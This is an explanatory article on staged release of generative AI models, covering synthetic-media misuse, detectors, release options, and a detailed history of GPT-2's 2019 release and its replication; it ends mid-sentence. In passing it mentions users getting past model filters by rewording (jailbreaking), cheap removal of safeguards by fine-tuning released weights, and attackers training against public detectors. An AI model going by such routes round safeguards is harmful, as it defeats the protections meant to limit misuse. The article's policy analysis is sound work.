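# Staged release of generative AI models, and sharing models and detectors to prepare for synthetic-media abuse

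## Generators, detectors and the reasons for delaying a release

Staged release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) model available in steps, by releasing progressively larger versions or giving access to more people, with time between steps to study the risks. It matters most for generators, models that produce text, images, audio or video. A voice generator that dubs a film into another language can also imitate a relative on the telephone, and a text generator that drafts letters can write fake news. The output of generators is usually called synthetic media, whether a generator made the whole item or altered a genuine recording. A developer that delays releasing a generator hopes that others will use the time to prepare for its misuse. In June 2019, the US Congress heard a related proposal that social media platforms and news organisations privately train generators, along with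 tools for detecting their output, and share them with one another.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) whether researchers should sometimes withhold AI findings or delay publishing them for security reasons, though they also stressed the good reasons for openness. In July 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone's *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* listed misuse that was already under way: face-swapping tools used to harass journalists, synthetic voices used in financial crime, and an alleged spy with a synthetic face. It added that people who know fakes exist can dismiss a genuine video as fake, even if no one has used a generator. Claims of fakery had already been used to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia.

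### How a model reaches its users

A developer trains a generator by running a program that works through a very large collection of examples and adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the output resembles the examples. For practical purposes, the weights are the model. Anyone with the weights and a strong enough computer can run the generator without asking its developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it produces. Fine-tuning can make a general model good at one task, but it can also remove safeguards. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite research showing that a small team with access to the weights can remove safeguards cheaply.

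A detector judges whether an item is synthetic; some authors in 2019 called it a discriminator. Detectors miss some synthetic items and wrongly flag some genuine ones. The second kind of error, a false positive, can lead a newsroom to drop a true story. Detectors have also tended to lag behind the models they are meant to catch. Solaiman (2023) observed in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that detection tools did worse as generators grew more powerful. Making a detector more widely available also makes it easier to evade, a problem researchers call the detection dilemma.

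Most people have no access to a generative model's weights. They use the model through a web page or an app while it runs on the developer's servers. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. In both cases the developer can log what each customer does, limit how much they produce, block requests, close accounts and withdraw the model altogether. These controls are imperfect, since users find wordings that get past the filters, a practice known as jailbreaking. But a developer that publishes the weights gives up nearly all of them at once. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) count the inability to decommission a model after its weights have got out as a risk in its own right. Weights released to a limited group may also spread further.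 Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's language model Llama leaked online one week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

Solaiman, then at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, arranged release options on a six-level scale from closed to open. She drew the levels from releases between 2018 and 2022.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example, as first released |
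|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or chosen samples | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step | OpenAI's language model GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A page or app that takes requests and returns output | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Use from other programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
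| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

Five of the levels describe what an outsider can do with a model at a given time, while staged release describes a change over time, usually towards openness. GPT-2, the first prominent example, came out in four sizes during 2019 and is now downloadable. Solaiman also treats gating, the vetting of users before they get access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. Gating works reasonably well on the developer's own servers, because the developer can revoke access. It is much weaker for downloads, because the developer cannot see whether an approved user has passed the weights to someone else. Solaiman still considers it a useful barrier.

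### What, when and to whom

Arguments about risky research easily become arguments about whether to publish it at all. Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted to replace that choice with a wider range of options, which they grouped under content, timing and distribution. They did not advocate any particular policy.

The content of a release is what the developer makes available. The options start with a system that anyone can run, followed by a system that users can modify, the source code, the training data and the trained model. A paper can describe the method in more or less detail. Developers can also choose whether to publish a list of harmful uses, since an idea can itself be dangerous. They can limit each item, for example by releasing a weaker version of the model or a smaller portion of the data.

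The simplest option is to release a model immediately, but a developer can also delay. It can set a release date in advance, as people who find software flaws commonly do, to give others time to fix the problem first. It can commit to reviewing the decision at regular intervals, such as every two months, based on the progress defenders have made. It can wait for an outside event, such as another group replicating or publicising the same technology. Or it can choose staged release, which Ovadya and Whittlestone define as releasing successively more powerful systems, either on a fixed timetable or when outside events trigger the next step.

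Distribution concerns who gets access. Access can be open to the general public, to applicants approved case by case, to people or organisations that have passed an audit and may then see everything at a given safety level, or to informal networks of research groups that trust one another and share a store of models. Staged release to growing groups of people involves both timing and distribution, as does model sharing, in which a developer gives a non-public model to chosen organisations under agreed terms.

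Developers of synthetic media were already using several of these options in 2019. The researchers behind Face2Face, a method for changing a person's facial expressions in a video in real time, did not release their code. Synthesia, which makes synthetic video, worked only with clients it had vetted closely. Lyrebird offered voice cloning but required users to speak particular phrases, so that they couldn't simply upload recordings of someone else. Developers can restrict a product without delaying its release, as Lyrebird did.

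The options for reducing risk in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still include staged release to limited groups, access through an API and restrictive licences. For developers that plan to publish weights, a common recommendation is now to offer the model through an API first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights only if the risks look small. Gipiškis and colleagues describe that sequence for general-purpose models, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recommends it for video generators, with test versions and fine-tuning on the developer's servers as the intermediate steps. An early, limited release lets the developer fix the model and lets outsiders prepare for it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* also found that popular open-weight video developers rarely report how they deal with sexual imagery made without consent.

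### From a published capability to sustained misuse

The case for delay starts from a claim about how research turns into harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone, adapting a typology by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguish three hazards according to whom they help:

- A product hazard is software that people can use for harm directly. It helps those with little skill, and those whose motive is so weak that any effort would put them off, such as people who deceive others online for fun.
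- A data hazard is detailed material such as a trained model, its training data or its code. It helps people with some technical ability who could not have done the research themselves.
- An attention hazard is research or publicity that points towards a harmful use. It helps people who had not realised that the technology could serve them.

Voice cloning can create all of these hazards. A free cloning app is a product hazard, a published voice model is a data hazard, and a news story explaining that criminals could use cloned voices for phishing (tricking people into giving up money or secrets) is an attention hazard. The remedies can conflict because keeping quiet reduces the attention hazard, but it may take some public concern before platforms build tools to recognise cloned voices or telephone companies make caller numbers harder to fake.

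None of this causes harm until somebody acts on it. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe three stages leading to harm, using voice cloning as their example. The first is awareness, and a group that already doctors voice clips for political manipulation will notice a cloning demonstration sooner than a group that does not. Noticing may not be enough, because a fraudster who sees the technology's potential may still have to convince a superior that it justifies the cost.

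The next stage is deployment, which means turning a capability into something usable. How hard this is depends on whether criminals need a machine-learning specialist, an ordinary programmer or nobody at all, and whether they can reproduce the system from the published papers and code. If they use a commercial product that requires the speaker's consent or marks its output, it also depends on how hard those safeguards are to bypass. Existing habits matter too. A gang that already runs telephone scams can use a cloned voice without changing anything else in its routine, and in the United States in 2019 it could easily make the call appear to come from a member of the victim's family.

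Whether misuse lasts depends on how much criminals gain from it. They may give up a technique that victims or platforms detect easily, and they may also give up one that works if they can't tell that it's working. Defences that reduce the gain can therefore help even if they don't involve the generator. For example, a telephone company that stops callers from faking their numbers makes cloned-voice fraud less rewarding.

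Two of the paper's examples show how much time can pass between stages. Generating fairly good synthetic faces had been possible for well over a year before websites let anyone do it instantly. Those sites were readily useful to the business of creating fake accounts, because a reverse image search can trace the photographs of real people that fraudsters had been using, but not a wholly synthetic face. Face2Face had existed for three years without anyone building it into an easy-to-use product, and Ovadya and Whittlestone thought this made harmful use vastly less likely.

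Ovadya and Whittlestone call the movement along this path an access ratchet, because widespread access to a technology is very hard to undo. Once a capability is easy to use and has proved profitable for misuse, defenders face a much worse problem than they did at the start. The absence of misuse so far is therefore weak reassurance, since it is equally true of a capability that nobody knows about and of one that is a single convenient app away from mass use. Delay can slow the ratchet but not reverse it. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest in a footnote that the extra time might be used to strengthen a "sociotechnical immune system" before purveyors of disinformation can use the new tools to win power, and then use that power to spread more disinformation and weaken any defence.

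### How long a delay lasts, and what it is for

Withholding a model works only until somebody else publishes one as good. The effective delay is therefore the shorter of two periods: the developer's own delay, and the time until an equivalent model is public. If *D* is the first period and *R* the second, both counted from the day the developer has a working model, then

effective delay = min(*D*, *R*).

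If a developer withholds a voice generator for nine months but another group publishes an equivalent after four, the developer has delayed the technology's availability by only four months. If it had planned to wait only two months, the other group's release would not have shortened the delay. Once an equivalent is public, further withholding has no benefit, but it still deprives people who would have used the model well. The form of the other group's release also matters, because an equivalent model behind a filtered API is less useful to a criminal than an equivalent set of weights.

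Nobody can observe *R* in advance, but past releases of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) give a rough idea. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 and 175 for Amazon Ergo in December. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months when it measured in May. The lag varies by ability. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

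Laboratories may have had models at the same level in private for some time before releasing them, in which case *R*, counted from the working model, is longer than the published lag. The published figures also come from broad tests of language models, so they are a poor guide to when a convincing voice cloner or video generator will become public. The difference between the general lag and the cyber lag shows that one average can mislead.

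If nobody prepares, a delay only moves the harm to a later date. Toner builds her strategy in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* on this point. She calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can get ready. In her account, a modest restriction widens the buffer by pushing back the date of wide availability, and better forecasting widens it by letting preparation start sooner. Forecasting matters because defenders who learn of a capability on the day of its release have had no time to prepare, however long the developer waited.

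Bernardi and colleagues sort the measures that could be taken during a delay by the point at which they interrupt the harm, with synthetic media in an election as one example. Some make misuse less likely, such as criminalising election interference or checking that social media accounts belong to humans. Others protect voters from the fakes that circulate, through public awareness campaigns, detection tools, and provenance metadata, which is signed information attached to a file recording how it was made and edited. A third group limits the damage afterwards, through a transparent investigation or, in the extreme, by holding the election again. Little of this work falls to the generator's developer. Legislators, platforms, newsrooms and election officials would have to do the rest, and most of them are slow to act.

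The most formal treatment of delayed release comes from software security. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of an AI system that can find software flaws, which helps both the attackers who exploit them and the defenders who patch them. A laboratory first chooses one of three policies: release to everyone at once, release to defenders alone for a chosen period, or an embargo on everyone. Attackers and defenders then race, one step a week. The defender needs more steps because it must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only a working exploit.

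When attackers and defenders both move from the oldest model in the study to the newest, the defenders' welfare rises only from −13.79 to −13.22 (in units where one week of a fully exposed flaw is a loss of 1), and attacks become more frequent. When only the defenders have the newest model, their welfare rises to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26. An embargo gives neither side a lead, so it does not produce this gain. For the latest pair of model generations, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks.

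It is uncertain how much of this applies to fake voices and videos. Each side's success rates are estimates from a language model playing five expert roles. More important, the analysis assumes that attackers stay one generation behind until the laboratory lets them catch up, which rules out independent replication. In the terms above, Landolt and colleagues chose the best *D* assuming that *R* never limits it. A general four-month lag would cut their 168 days short, but the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured for cyber capabilities would not. The structure of the analysis does carry over. Defenders gain more from time when they have the model and attackers do not than from time when neither side has it, and this is the main reason for sharing a withheld generator with the people who must detect its output.

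### Objections to withholding

Critics of delay have most often called it futile, arguing that if the motive to build something is strong enough, somebody else will build and publish it. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) reports that when OpenAI held back GPT-2, the researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that doing so was either pointless or a media strategy for creating hype. Falling costs support the critics' argument. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and a company's claim two years later to match it for a tenth of that. Toner argues more generally that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. A policy that tries to keep such an ability rare permanently must therefore monitor more and more people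 and becomes less effective over time.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use the term counterfactual possession for cases in which an attacker would have got the knowledge without publication. They accept that the case for withholding is weaker if attackers would have made the discovery independently or learned it from other attackers. But they argue that researchers should disregard the possibility that another laboratory would soon have published the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, since otherwise every group could excuse its own decision to publish by saying that another would have published. Shevlane and Dafoe also note that publication most helps attackers who can apply the research but could not have produced it, and a leading laboratory's ability to replicate the work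 matters little for this group.

The reply is a good one about responsibility, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. *R* ends once one group publishes, whatever rule the others were following. Futility is also a matter of degree. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against heavy restriction because it can gain a few months at most, and they want defenders across society to work on resilience. Yet they accept that testing models before release could, if done well, help defenders by giving them more time. Toner also rejects indefinite restriction but wants to keep the existing lag of months or years. So these writers disagree mostly about how much government power a short delay is worth.

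Another objection to delaying a release is that defenders need to study an attack before they can stop it. The team behind Grover, a generator of fake news, and Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, both defended publication with this argument, which they borrowed from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe think it often holds there, because a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and an automatic update delivers it to every user. They contrast this with the case of a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. There was no cheap remedy short of giving up master keys, so disclosure helped burglars at least as directly as it helped landlords. Voice cloning seems closer to the master-key case, because it exploits people's trust in a voice they know,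 which a software update can't fix.

Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since they can learn from a detection system's design what to avoid. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention spam filtering as a field where some secrecy is reportedly still crucial. Defenders may still need access to generators, but these points suggest that the access need not come through public release.

Restricting access also concentrates power. If a few laboratories decide who may use the strongest generators, they shape how the technology develops and whose interests it serves. Solaiman points out that most of these laboratories are large companies in Western countries whose systems reach the whole world. A developer that restricts its model keeps the critical decisions for itself, even when it shares generously. Whittlestone and Ovadya answer that settled procedures and outside institutions could make such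 decisions legitimate and stop a laboratory from citing misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself. Biology and computer security have such institutions, but the AI field would have to build them. Solaiman, writing more than three years later, still found no standards body for AI releases. Until one exists, the objection remains mostly valid. Bernardi and colleagues offer a partial solution, because a society better prepared for misuse can accept more openness.

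Finally, a developer that explains why it is withholding a model tells criminals what the model is good for, a risk known as an attention hazard. The announcement may also alarm the public out of proportion to the danger. How much a warning gives away depends on what its audience already knows. Shevlane and Dafoe note that warning defenders is redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, and the same reasoning applies to attackers. After news reports of thefts by synthetic voice appeared in July 2019, a general warning about voice fraud taught criminals very little, though a detailed recipe would still have taught them something. Ovadya and Whittlestone recommend care with the press and the development of safe ways to discuss risks, and Whittlestone and Ovadya add that laboratories could coordinate how they explain a restriction, to avoid public mistrust.

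### Four obstacles in practice

Even someone persuaded by these replies has to decide which research to hold back, and Ovadya and Whittlestone give four reasons this is hard.

The composition problem is that two harmless pieces of research can combine into a harmful one. A reviewer who assesses each separately will pass both. This may be especially troublesome in machine learning, where adapting a model from one task to another works so well.

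The slow drip problem arises because research mostly advances in small steps. No single paper makes voice cloning useful to fraudsters, so there is no obvious point at which to start delaying releases, and each author can truthfully say that the previous paper was nearly as dangerous.

The conflation problem arises when the capability a field is trying to develop is itself the one that can be used to cause harm. A system that holds a convincing conversation can support lonely people or manipulate people on a large scale, and researchers cannot develop one ability without the other. This limits how much steering research towards beneficial ends can achieve.

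The defector problem is that some groups may ignore an agreement to hold back and gain an advantage by doing so. Gipiškis and colleagues describe the same problem among today's developers, because if several companies restrict similar models and one releases its own without limits, malicious users will turn to that one. This problem bears more directly on delay than the other three, because a single defector sets *R* for everybody.

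Ovadya and Whittlestone concede all this but still think that release practices could substantially reduce harm if they slow the spread of misuse. They treat expectations about future systems as a separate source of disagreement. People who expect much more dangerous systems soon have reason to practise restraint early, on models that may not need it, because norms and institutions take time to build, while those who think such systems are distant or unlikely see only the drawbacks. OpenAI took the first view in February 2019, when it described the staged release of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

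## GPT-2: a release in four stages, February to November 2019

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the language model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could continue almost any passage a user gave it. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), the Washington think tank CNAS described a sample in which the model, given two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes, wrote a coherent nine-paragraph news article.

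OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the misuses that worried the laboratory: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or fake content on social media, and automated spam and phishing. Even on subjects that were common in its training text, such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced reasonable samples only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. But OpenAI had found that after fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, the model could write a review with a chosen star rating, which could be useful to a seller of fake reviews.

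OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version of the model, a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. Miles Brundage, an OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, told the reporter James Vincent that releasing the full model would be "irreversible". *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing* (Vincent, 2019) reports that OpenAI's policy director compared GPT-2 to face-swapping software, which its makers had published as open source and people around the world soon used to make pornography without the subjects' consent.

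OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped only to limit how many groups could do so at first, which would give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It did not commit to releasing the full model, and it did not use the phrase "staged release" until May. OpenAI later wrote that it had kept to its "original staged release plan", but it had not announced such a plan in February.

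### Larger models in May, August and November

Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, or weights. OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million, so sources from 2019 use both sets of figures for the same models.

| Date in 2019 | Model released | Share of full size | Published with it | Still withheld from the public |
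|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Paper and code for producing text | The three larger models, training code, training data |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples from all four models, part of the training data, a basic detection method | The two larger models, most of the training data |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Technical report and model-sharing agreement | The full model, most of the training data |
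| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Code and a trained detector | Most of the training data |

In May, OpenAI said it would use both staged release and sharing with partners. It judged that the 355-million-parameter model carried more risk of misuse than the first model but substantially less than the full one, and that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million version. It had also considered how easily different users could get coherent text out of each size, how much human work was still necessary, when others were likely to publish an equivalent, what misuse had already appeared, and the demand for harmless uses. OpenAI did not say how it weighed these factors, and it remained uncertain about some of them.

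The samples OpenAI published in May probably mattered more to outside researchers than the new model did. OpenAI released about 250,000 texts for each model and setting, including texts from the two models it was still withholding. The settings differed in whether OpenAI restricted the model to the most likely candidates for each next word, which changes the statistical patterns a detector can look for. A university group could now build and test a detector for the full model without having the model, although it could not fine-tune the model to see whether the detector still worked.

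VentureBeat dated the release of the 774-million-parameter model to 20 August, almost exactly when OpenAI had promised to return to the subject. OpenAI had become more worried because partners' experiments showed that readers found GPT-2's articles nearly as credible as real ones, and because its own detectors were not accurate enough. But it had found no malicious use, and other groups had already replicated the model. It planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model gave it a reason to stop.

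When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said that readers found the text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, and that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of spam and phishing. Others had also published larger language models since August. OpenAI released the model partly to help people detect GPT-2's output and partly to give the field a complete test case. It also released a detector, which could help defenders but, as OpenAI acknowledged, could also let attackers practise evasion.

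OpenAI had limited evidence about misuse. It could not see how people used the models they downloaded, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. As Ovadya and Whittlestone argued that summer, the absence of known misuse offers little reassurance. OpenAI's partners had also given it a new reason for concern by showing that someone could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda.

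### The four partners

OpenAI named four partners in August, and let them study the full model while it was still private:

- Cornell University, where Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain worked on the project, studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies explored how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2 online.
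- The University of Oregon developed "bias probes", which test a model for prejudice.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods could detect GPT-2's output after fine-tuning on specialised text, and whether a detector built for one language model would work on another.

OpenAI said the results would inform its next release decision, and cited Cornell's and Middlebury's findings when it published the full model. The partnerships did less to prepare the people who would have to deal with misuse. All four partners were academic institutions, and OpenAI named no social media platform, news organisation or email provider among them. The Texas project came closest to building a defence.

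### The sharing agreement

In August OpenAI also published a non-commercial legal agreement that other organisations could adapt to share models with each other. A partner that wants to fine-tune a model generally needs its weights, so the agreement replaced some of the developer's technical controls with legal duties.

Partners could use the model only for purposes OpenAI had approved. A university that received GPT-2 to study detection could not turn it into a product, or lend it to another department for a different project, without permission. Partners also had to ask OpenAI before pursuing a new idea, which slows exploratory research.

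The partner also had to report on its work every four weeks. OpenAI could not monitor a university's computers, so it depended on these reports to learn of a worrying result before the research was finished. This may be the most useful term for a staged release, since a developer deciding when to release the next stage can't wait a year for a journal article.

The partner had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could veto publication only on safety grounds. The terms therefore did not allow OpenAI to suppress a study for making the model look bad. But a finding that embarrasses a developer, such as that its detector is easy to fool, would often also help an attacker, and OpenAI had a conflict of interest in deciding whether such a finding was a safety risk.

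Finally, the partner's liability was unlimited. This gave a partner a strong reason to guard the model, since it might have to pay for the consequences of a leak. A large university can perhaps accept such a clause, but an organisation without lawyers or much money, such as a local newspaper or a small fact-checking charity, probably can't.

### Attempts to replicate the model

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations difficult because they involved unpublished systems and it often didn't know whom to approach at other organisations. Several companies had also limited their releases. Hugging Face, then known for its language software, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, and the researchers behind the fake-news generator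 Grover took a similar approach. The chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the full GPT-2.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first person to announce that he would publish a replica of the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he wrote that he had taught himself machine learning and estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project. Google provided computing that would have cost him far more, free of charge, through a programme that lends its specialised chips to researchers and had not asked him for formal qualifications. In June he said he would release the model on 1 July unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to.

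Leahy explained his reasons in an essay of about 11,000 words and asked readers to change his mind. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes him at length, OpenAI contacted him almost immediately. He spent an hour talking to Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI, and came away with a better opinion of them but still inclined to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, persuaded him not to publish.

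Shlegeris was concerned with future models more than with GPT-2. He argued that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers should already be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. If laboratories expected others to mock or overtake them for delaying a release, they would all learn to hurry. Leahy accepted this, though he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself. His decision fits the rule Shevlane and Dafoe later proposed, that one should act as one would want the whole field to act.

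In his *Addendum* (2019), Leahy admitted that he had made mistakes in testing the model, and that with OpenAI's help he now knew it was much weaker than GPT-2. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and lower scores are better. On three standard tests GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. He doubted that it was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He still withheld it, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model and because publishing it would have undermined his argument. Some commenters on LessWrong called the gesture purely symbolic. The case is a weak test of whether appeals to shared norms can stop a replica from spreading, because the model he withheld was weaker than he had first thought.

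Two master's students at Brown University did publish their model. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes how they adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and others had voted for. Neither student had worked on language models before. They estimated that the computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided it free, as it had for Leahy. Their model had 1.5 billion parameters, like the full GPT-2, and similar perplexities on most tests.

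The Brown team argued for publication because OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, which they had shown it was not. Since many other people could do the same, and large language models were the best available tool for recognising generated text, they thought a public model would help defenders more than attackers. They had also tried several times to ask the GPT-2 researchers about details of the model and its evaluation, without success. Leahy, who had announced a deadline, heard from OpenAI almost at once. The comparison is imperfect, since the Brown team was asking technical questions and Leahy was threatening a release, but it suggests that OpenAI had no dependable channel for talking to people who were copying its work.

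Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported new interest in the students' OpenWebText dataset after chatbots became popular. The cost of replication also kept falling. By May 2024, a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in an hour and a half for $20, according to Willison's *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024).

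### The effective delay

The full model became public through OpenAI on 5 November 2019, 264 days after the announcement. The date of OpenGPT-2 is possible to narrow down to a few days. Gokaslan and Cohen's post mentions the 774-million model, so they wrote it no earlier than 20 August, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) was already describing Cohen's open-source version on 29 August. A public equivalent therefore existed 187 to 196 days after the announcement, and

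effective delay = min(264, 187 to 196) ≈ 190 days,

or a little over six months out of nearly nine. For the remaining ten weeks or so, OpenAI was withholding a model that anyone could get from somebody else.

OpenAI had the model before announcing it, so both periods began somewhat earlier, but the ten-week difference between them is unchanged. OpenGPT-2 was not an exact copy, and if it was clearly worse, the effective delay was closer to nine months. But OpenAI released its own 774-million-parameter model in the same few days, and readers found it almost as convincing as the full one, so for fake news in particular, August looks like the right end date.

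If Leahy's replica had been as good as he first believed and he had published it on 1 July, the delay would have lasted 137 days. That figure covers only public access. A government or company that privately trained its own copy in the spring would have had an equivalent model from then on, and OpenAI would probably never have known.

### The dispute over OpenAI's decision

Much of the criticism in February concerned publicity. OpenAI had given some journalists access to the full model before the announcement, and the headlines that followed suggested the model was too dangerous to release. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, the decision to withhold the model immediately overshadowed the research. Delip Rao, an expert in text generation who had worked on detecting fake news, told Vincent that OpenAI had given the press its narrative and had not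 done enough to prove that the model was dangerous. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and research director at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" on Twitter.

Brundage replied that people should distinguish what OpenAI had said from what others said about it. OpenAI had told journalists that the model sometimes broke down and had hoped they would see this for themselves. He also conceded that OpenAI should have distinguished more clearly between GPT-2's abilities and the risks of the stronger systems that would follow. The distinction matters because the case for withholding GPT-2 is quite different if the main purpose was to practice for those systems.

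Rao objected to the risk itself on the grounds that fake news is mostly copied and pasted from other stories, so the quality of the writing rarely limits it. He added that spam filters look at signals such as the sender's internet address and recent activity as well as the text. He was right that much of the misuse OpenAI had listed was not limited by the difficulty of producing text. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in The Gradient to Hugh Zhang's call in the same magazine for open publication, defended OpenAI by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. This argument is a better response to the familiar comparison with Photoshop than to Rao's objection.

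Researchers also complained about access. AI researchers normally publish the code and model behind a paper so that others can check the results and build on them, and many critics thought this mattered even more for dangerous work. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, who made the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), reported a largely negative reaction among language researchers. Sam Bowman, a language researcher whom OpenAI had thanked for comments on a draft of the announcement, called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019).

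Anandkumar added that recreating GPT-2 took more computing power than most academics had, but that a determined and well-funded group, including a state that runs online propaganda, could do it fairly easily. The restriction would therefore stop the people most likely to study the model but not those most likely to abuse it. OpenGPT-2 partly supports her argument, though the two students who built it needed free computing from Google. But the delay did hinder attackers who could have used published weights but could not have trained the model themselves.

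Brundage said OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the problem and was thinking of letting more people test the model. In the same week, he and his colleague Amanda Askell raised the possibility of giving access to vetted researchers and companies, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. The samples and partnerships that followed in May widened access somewhat, but four partners is a small number for a whole field.

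The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticized OpenAI's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the phrase means telling a software maker about a flaw privately and allowing reasonable time for a fix before making it public. EFF pointed out that there was no software maker to tell about fake news, and that OpenAI had given neither a date nor a plan for full release. It thought OpenAI should at least offer the model to academics, and should consult independent researchers before making such decisions. OpenAI published a plan in May and released the full model in November, but EFF's other objections still applied.

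By August, opinion had softened a little. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had been "a useful experiment". Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had achieved little because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had helped to build Grover, praised the gradual release but questioned the fanfare. Cohen still thought that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. In October, an outside assessment in Lawfare credited OpenAI with reducing one drawback of secrecy by sharing the model with trusted partners, but judged the company's view of risk too narrow because it had considered mainly deliberate misuse and bias.

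Clark, the policy director, argued that a field hoping to build far more powerful systems needs examples of how to handle risky research, and has to create them if none exist. OpenAI also acknowledged in November that motivated people can replicate language models whether or not the developer releases them. Together, these replies justify the episode more as practice than as protection. Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, seemed to hold something like this view five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing predictions about AI to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

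### Recommendations and publication norms

OpenAI drew three recommendations from the episode. The first was that AI organisations should build frameworks for weighing the benefits and harms of publication, since it had found this difficult to do before a release, as its list of considerations from May shows. The second was to build the legal and technical means for outsiders to help analyse risks before a model is public. The third was to build communication channels between organisations, because research groups usually keep unfinished work to themselves. With regular contact, OpenAI might have known in the spring roughly how long its delay could last.

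It also identified three problems with sharing models privately:

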